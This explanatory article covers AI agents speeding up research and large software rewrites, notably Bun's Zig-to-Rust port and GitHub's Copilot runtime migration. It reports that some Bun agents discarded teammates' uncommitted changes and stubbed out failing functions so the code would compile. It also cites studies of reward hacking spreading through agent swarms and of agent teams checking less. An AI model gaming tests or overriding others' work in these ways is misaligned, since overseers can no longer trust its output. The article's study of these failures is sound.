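On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, summarises its main result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). From October 2025 to October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as in the previous twelve months on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Rundown AI gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup, but it had no controlled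 experiment. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons and more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders largely cannot check the explanation.

Cotra calculates that Anthropic's researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

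This estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. Under that assumption, labour must become 6.3 times as productive for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour's exponent in the formula is 0.7 instead of 0.5, labour only needs to become 3.7 times as productive. Cotra describes the tenfold figure as very uncertain.

An agent with an unaided success rate of 46% can still make a researcher three times as fast, because researchers rarely have to start again when it fails. For example, a task might take three hours by hand, or half an hour to request from the agent and check. If a failed attempt takes another 45 minutes to repair with the agent's help, the average time is 54 minutes, and the researcher is 3.3 times as fast. If the researcher has to do the whole task by hand after a failure, the average is 127 minutes, and the researcher is only 1.4 times as fast. Even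 with an 80% success rate, the researcher would be only 2.7 times as fast if every failure had to be redone from the beginning.

Researchers can also drop the tasks on which the agents fail. If each task takes three hours by hand, a researcher working alone would finish fewer than three in an eight-hour day. With agents, the researcher could spend five hours requesting and checking ten tasks, of which 4.6 succeed on average, and use the remaining three hours to do one by hand. That makes 5.6 finished tasks, about twice as many. Dropping failed tasks works when any of several experiments would be useful, but not when the project needs the one that failed.

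OpenAI's researchers seem to work with many agents at once. In October, more than two thirds of them had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, and agents ran for an average of about 46 hours a day per researcher, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August. If a researcher's time is worth $300 an hour, to take an illustrative figure, the AI would have to save eight hours a day to pay for itself, though OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than list prices.

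In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months' access to the latest agents. If six people with agents can do as much as ten without them, each is about 1.7 times as productive, which is far below ten times. This estimate is uncertain because the survey question was hypothetical and developers have misjudged their gains from AI before.

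For a tenfold gain, a three-hour task would have to take 18 minutes of a researcher's time, which is less than the half hour allowed above for the request and check alone. Either requests and checks are much quicker at Anthropic, or its agents fail far less often, or doubling progress requires a smaller gain than it does in Cotra's model.

METR's estimate for Anthropic comes from an index of benchmarks, which mostly contain clearly defined tasks, while OpenAI's completion rates cover whatever its researchers asked for. If benchmark scores rise faster than performance at work, a doubling of progress on the index could mean a smaller acceleration in useful research. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration with a model that tied with Fable 5.1 on the Epoch index, which suggests at least that a model with good benchmark scores doesn't automatically speed up a whole research programme.

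People still make many of the decisions that agents handle badly. OpenAI's interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic describes how Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer may have spent only a few minutes on this, but Claude could not have finished the job without an answer.

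## Two large rewrites by agents: Bun and GitHub's Copilot

Agents that fail at nearly half of their tasks can still finish a very large job if a program can detect which attempts failed. Rewriting software in another language is often a job like this, because the old version and its tests show what the new one should do. In May 2026, one engineer used Claude to port the roughly 535,000 lines of Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, to another language in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months.

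Engineers used to avoid large rewrites. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites a 2000 essay in which Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. One reason to avoid them is that they can run late. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take 18 or more, because the team keeps adding features to the old version and then has to add them to the new one. When a rewrite takes 11 days, the team has little time to add features to the old version.

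### Sixty-four Claudes and 1,448 files

Jarred Sumner wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers have to free memory themselves. Many of Bun's crashes and leaks came from freeing memory twice, too early or never. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he made the switch using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

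Sumner wanted a literal translation that kept Bun's structure and left any tidying for later. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents then went through every field of every data structure to work out how long its memory had to stay valid. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448.

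He ran about 50 "workflows", each a loop for one stage of the job. In a typical loop, one Claude wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. At the peak, four workflows ran at once, each with 16 Claudes and its own copy of the project, and together they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

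None of this code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow sorted by file and divided among the 64 Claudes. Next the agents got the program to start, then got its commands to run, then worked through the failing tests. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they work for both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux they make almost 1.4 million separate checks.

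Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, agents were running commands that set aside or discarded each other's uncommitted changes, so Sumner banned those commands. Some agents, told to make the code compile, replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

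Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing the loops when he found a problem, instead of repairing the code by hand. He also compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side. Before merging, he made sure the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped or deleted any. The AI bill was about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, but adds that Bun would never have spent that year on a rewrite. The time saved therefore overstates the gain, as it does for any job that people would not do without agents.

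### Nineteen regressions

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and his team had fixed them all. The Rust version has roughly 780,000 lines, so that is about one regression per 41,000 lines.

Most of the bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, so a reviewer could easily miss them. In Zig, a check called `assert` always runs the code inside it. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which runs that code only in test builds. One of these checks also added a file to a list that Bun needed to reload web pages during development, so the released builds never added the file.

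Another regression came from an unfinished translation. Where the Zig code used a larger value, an agent had written 64 as a placeholder and marked it as one in a comment. The placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit. The tests passed, and two reviewers should have seen that line.

The new version also fixed 128 bugs that Sumner could reproduce in the old one. When he built the same small project 2,000 times in one process, the old version ended up using 6,745 MB of memory and the new one 609 MB. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. It starts slightly faster, and there have been few complaints. The programmer Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. Outside Claude Code, the Rust version was available only as a preview in July, so there may be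 more regressions than the 19 already known.

### One component at a time at GitHub

The Copilot runtime is the agent's scaffold. It was written in TypeScript and needed Node.js, a separate system, to run. GitHub wanted other programs in six languages to be able to include it directly. Toub, the Microsoft engineer who documented the Copilot agent's work on .NET, describes the rewrite in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). He thinks a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before agents.

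Toub estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. According to Engineer's Codex, he estimated that the rewrite took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of his own time, spread over the three and a half months. Unlike Sumner, Toub replaced the program piece by piece. Each pull request moved one component to Rust and went straight into the main code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that there were 128 pull requests and that N-API, an interface through which Node.js programs can call compiled code, let the remaining TypeScript and the finished Rust work together. GitHub shipped 135 releases during the rewrite.

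| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new language | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| New code | about 780,000 lines | over 800,000 lines |
| Duration | 11 days | 14.5 weeks |
| AI bill | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Method | everything at once | one component per pull request |
| Estimate without agents | 3 engineers for a year | a team for one to two years |

Replacing one component at a time makes failures easier to trace, because a fault that appears after a release probably comes from one of the few components that just changed. Frequent releases also let users find faults that the tests miss. Sumner rejected gradual replacement because it needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts, and teams do not always remove that code.

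GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) accepts this only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the code that connects the runtime to other languages. The $120,000 doesn't include their hours. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when run as a separate process, and 6 to 21 times as fast when run inside another program. Running it inside another program is still optional.

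Jovanović also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. At an illustrative rate of 400 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to read them once. Reading everything would use up most of the time the agents saved.

### Why 60% per attempt can be enough

The .NET maintainers at Microsoft merged about 61% of all the pull requests they started with the Copilot agent. Suppose that an agent translates a file correctly 60% of the time, that its attempts are independent, and that an automatic test catches every error. The chance of at least one correct translation in three attempts is

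1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

or about 94%. With Bun's 1,448 files, three attempts at each would leave about 93 unfinished, and eight would leave fewer than one on average. Most files need only one or two attempts, so the whole job takes about 2,400. Without a test, even an agent that got 99.9% of files right would have only a 23% chance of getting all 1,448 right.

Automatic checks also make the break-even success rate very low. If Sumner worked twelve hours on each of the 11 days, he spent 132 hours on the port. Three engineers working for a year would spend about 5,300 hours, so the break-even rate is only 2.5% counting his time alone. Adding the AI bill, converted to hours at the $150 an hour METR paid developers in its first trial, raises the rate to about 23%, which is still far below 60%.

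Sumner's figures are consistent with steady progress through retries. In the two days after the first full automatic test run, the number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23, halving about every nine hours. At that pace, fixing the last 23 would have taken about 40 more hours, and on Linux every test passed after another day and a half. Windows took longer, and some tests kept failing on and off until the merge. It helped that the agents received the error from each failing test, so they weren't just repeating the same attempt, and that the Zig version showed every piece was possible.

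### Stubborn failures and weak tests

In other work the failures may not be independent. Suppose an agent always gets half of the pieces right, never gets 30% of them right, and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining 20%. Its success rate is still 60%, but three attempts raise it only to 67.5%, and more attempts can't raise it above 70%.

A weak test does a different kind of damage, because the agent stops trying as soon as a faulty piece passes. If the test accepts every correct piece but also misses a share f of the faulty ones, then the share of accepted pieces that are correct is

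p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 60% and f = 20%, this is 88%, however many attempts the agent may make. More attempts even increase the number of hidden faults, from 8% of all pieces after one attempt to 11% after three. The rest of the table assumes that the test's misses are random:

| Up to three attempts per piece | Correct | Hidden fault | Still failing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, perfect test | 94% | 0% | 6% |
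| Stubborn failures, perfect test | 67.5% | 0% | 32.5% |
| Independent attempts, test misses 20% of faults | 85% | 11% | 3% |
| Stubborn failures, test misses 20% of faults | 66% | 18% | 17% |

The last row is the worst for users, because the agent keeps resubmitting pieces that it can't do until some of them slip through.

Whether a test is available can also decide which model to use. On the benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 runs each, researchers at Microsoft found that Kimi-K3 passed 476 tasks at least once but only 68 every time. Claude Opus 5 passed 401 at least once and 241 every time. Given 20 attempts and a perfect test, Kimi-K3 would complete 94% of the tasks and Opus 5 would complete 79%. Someone who can't check the results would be better off with Opus 5. Opus 5's attempts were clearly not independent, since no single success rate could produce both 241 tasks passed every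 time and 106 failed every time.

Engineers can estimate f, the share of faults their tests miss, by adding faults on purpose. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Claude Code plugin that runs the old and new programs on the same inputs, compares the results, and then adds defects to see whether the tests catch them. If the tests miss 20 of 100 added defects, f is about 20%, provided that those defects resemble the agent's real mistakes. These tests might also have missed the `debug_assert!` fault if they ran only on debug builds.

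Even a good set of tests leaves out things that users have come to rely on. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes this problem in the service that customers' programs use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but the tests alone weren't enough for Anthropic's engineers to trust it. They instead compared it with the old Python service, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. This kind of comparison can reveal quirks that nobody thought to test for, as long as somebody sends the inputs that trigger them.

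### When agents work in teams

When 64 agents work on one project, bad behaviour by one can also spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

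This matters a great deal for the retry arithmetic, because if agents learn from each other how to get past the test, more attempts will be faulty and a larger share of the faulty ones will pass, across many pieces at once. The empty functions in the Bun port are a mild example, since they compiled without doing the work. Sumner's new rule for reviewers seems to have stopped this, and so worked better than rejection did in Vaid's experiments, possibly because it kept the workarounds out of the shared code, where other agents might have copied them. But this is a single case with no control group, so Vaid's result is the better guide to what teams of agents do.

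Agents may also check less when they work in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks and found that teams could act less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

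Sumner's arrangement looks sensible in this light. His reviewers wrote no code and only looked for faults, so that responsibility was clearly theirs. But the writer and both reviewers were Claude, so they could all overlook the same faults. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of faults would together miss 4% if their misses were independent, but 20% if they always missed the same faults, which is no better than one reviewer alone.

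### Software with no earlier version

Companies have more reason to publish successful rewrites than failed ones, and these two had unusually good conditions. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a post on software researcher Arie van Deursen's blog, criticises a Microsoft job advertisement for its goal of having one engineer rewrite a million lines in a month. Sumner ported Bun at about one and a half times that speed. But the post is concerned with executives in government and finance who would love to believe that their old systems can be modernised as quickly. Bun's speed is weak evidence for that when a system has few tests and part of its behaviour depends on things outside the code.

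For some new software, the correct behavior is already partly specified. sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite* describes vinext, which one engineer built in about a week for roughly $1,100 in tokens. It reproduces 94% of the interface of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. The code was new, but Next.js is well documented, and the agents used that documentation to work out what to build.

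When people build a new product, they have to decide what counts as right as they go. Engineer's Codex gives examples such as how an interface should feel and whether a function needs to exist at all. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes one such product, an internal tool that a team at OpenAI built without writing any code by hand. It took five months, an estimated tenth of the usual time. Engineers direct the agents, and daily users find faults that tests miss. The project is evidence that agents can write a whole new product, but not that they can do it unsupervised.

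Tests for new software can also contain the same misunderstanding as the code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a case in which an agent wrote scientific software that passed its numerical tests, but the supervising physicist noticed that one calculation was physically invalid. More retries against those tests could not have revealed the error.

After the software works, somebody has to keep it working. Malo and colleagues compare the costs of building software and buying it. A simplified version of their formula for building, over T months, is

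cost = B + V + T(h + m) + F

Here B is the cost of writing the software, V is the cost of verifying it, h and m are the monthly costs of running and maintaining it, and F is the expected cost of failures. Agents clearly reduce B, but their effect on the other terms is less certain. Malo and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which developers worked faster at first with an AI tool, but their code became more complex and stayed that way.

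Suppose, using invented figures, that a program takes 400 hours to write, 100 to verify and 10 a month to maintain. Over three years, the total is 860 hours, not counting hosting or failures. If agents cut the writing to 40 hours, the total falls to 500. But if people understand the code less well and maintenance doubles to 20 hours a month, the total returns to 860. For software that people use for years, a modest increase in monthly maintenance can easily outweigh a large reduction in writing time.

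Bun avoided part of this problem by translating its code literally. Anyone who understood the Zig code can find their way around the Rust code, so the team kept most of its knowledge. The translation also carried over some awkward code. About 4% of the Rust is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler doesn't enforce all of its memory rules, and the team still has to reduce that share. Software that an agent writes from scratch has no earlier version that the team already knows. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, mentions the view that code becomes inherited code as soon as an agent writes it, because no person made the individual decisions. On that view, its maintainers are like people who take over a project after its authors have left.

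Agents can do some of the maintenance too. Bun's team runs a fuzzer on all of Bun's parsers around the clock, feeding them random variations of input until something breaks. When the fuzzer finds a bug, Claude writes a fix and a test that reproduces the problem, and people review both. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 pull requests. A fuzzer can detect a crash without any information about what the program is for, but it can't detect that a feature does the wrong thing.
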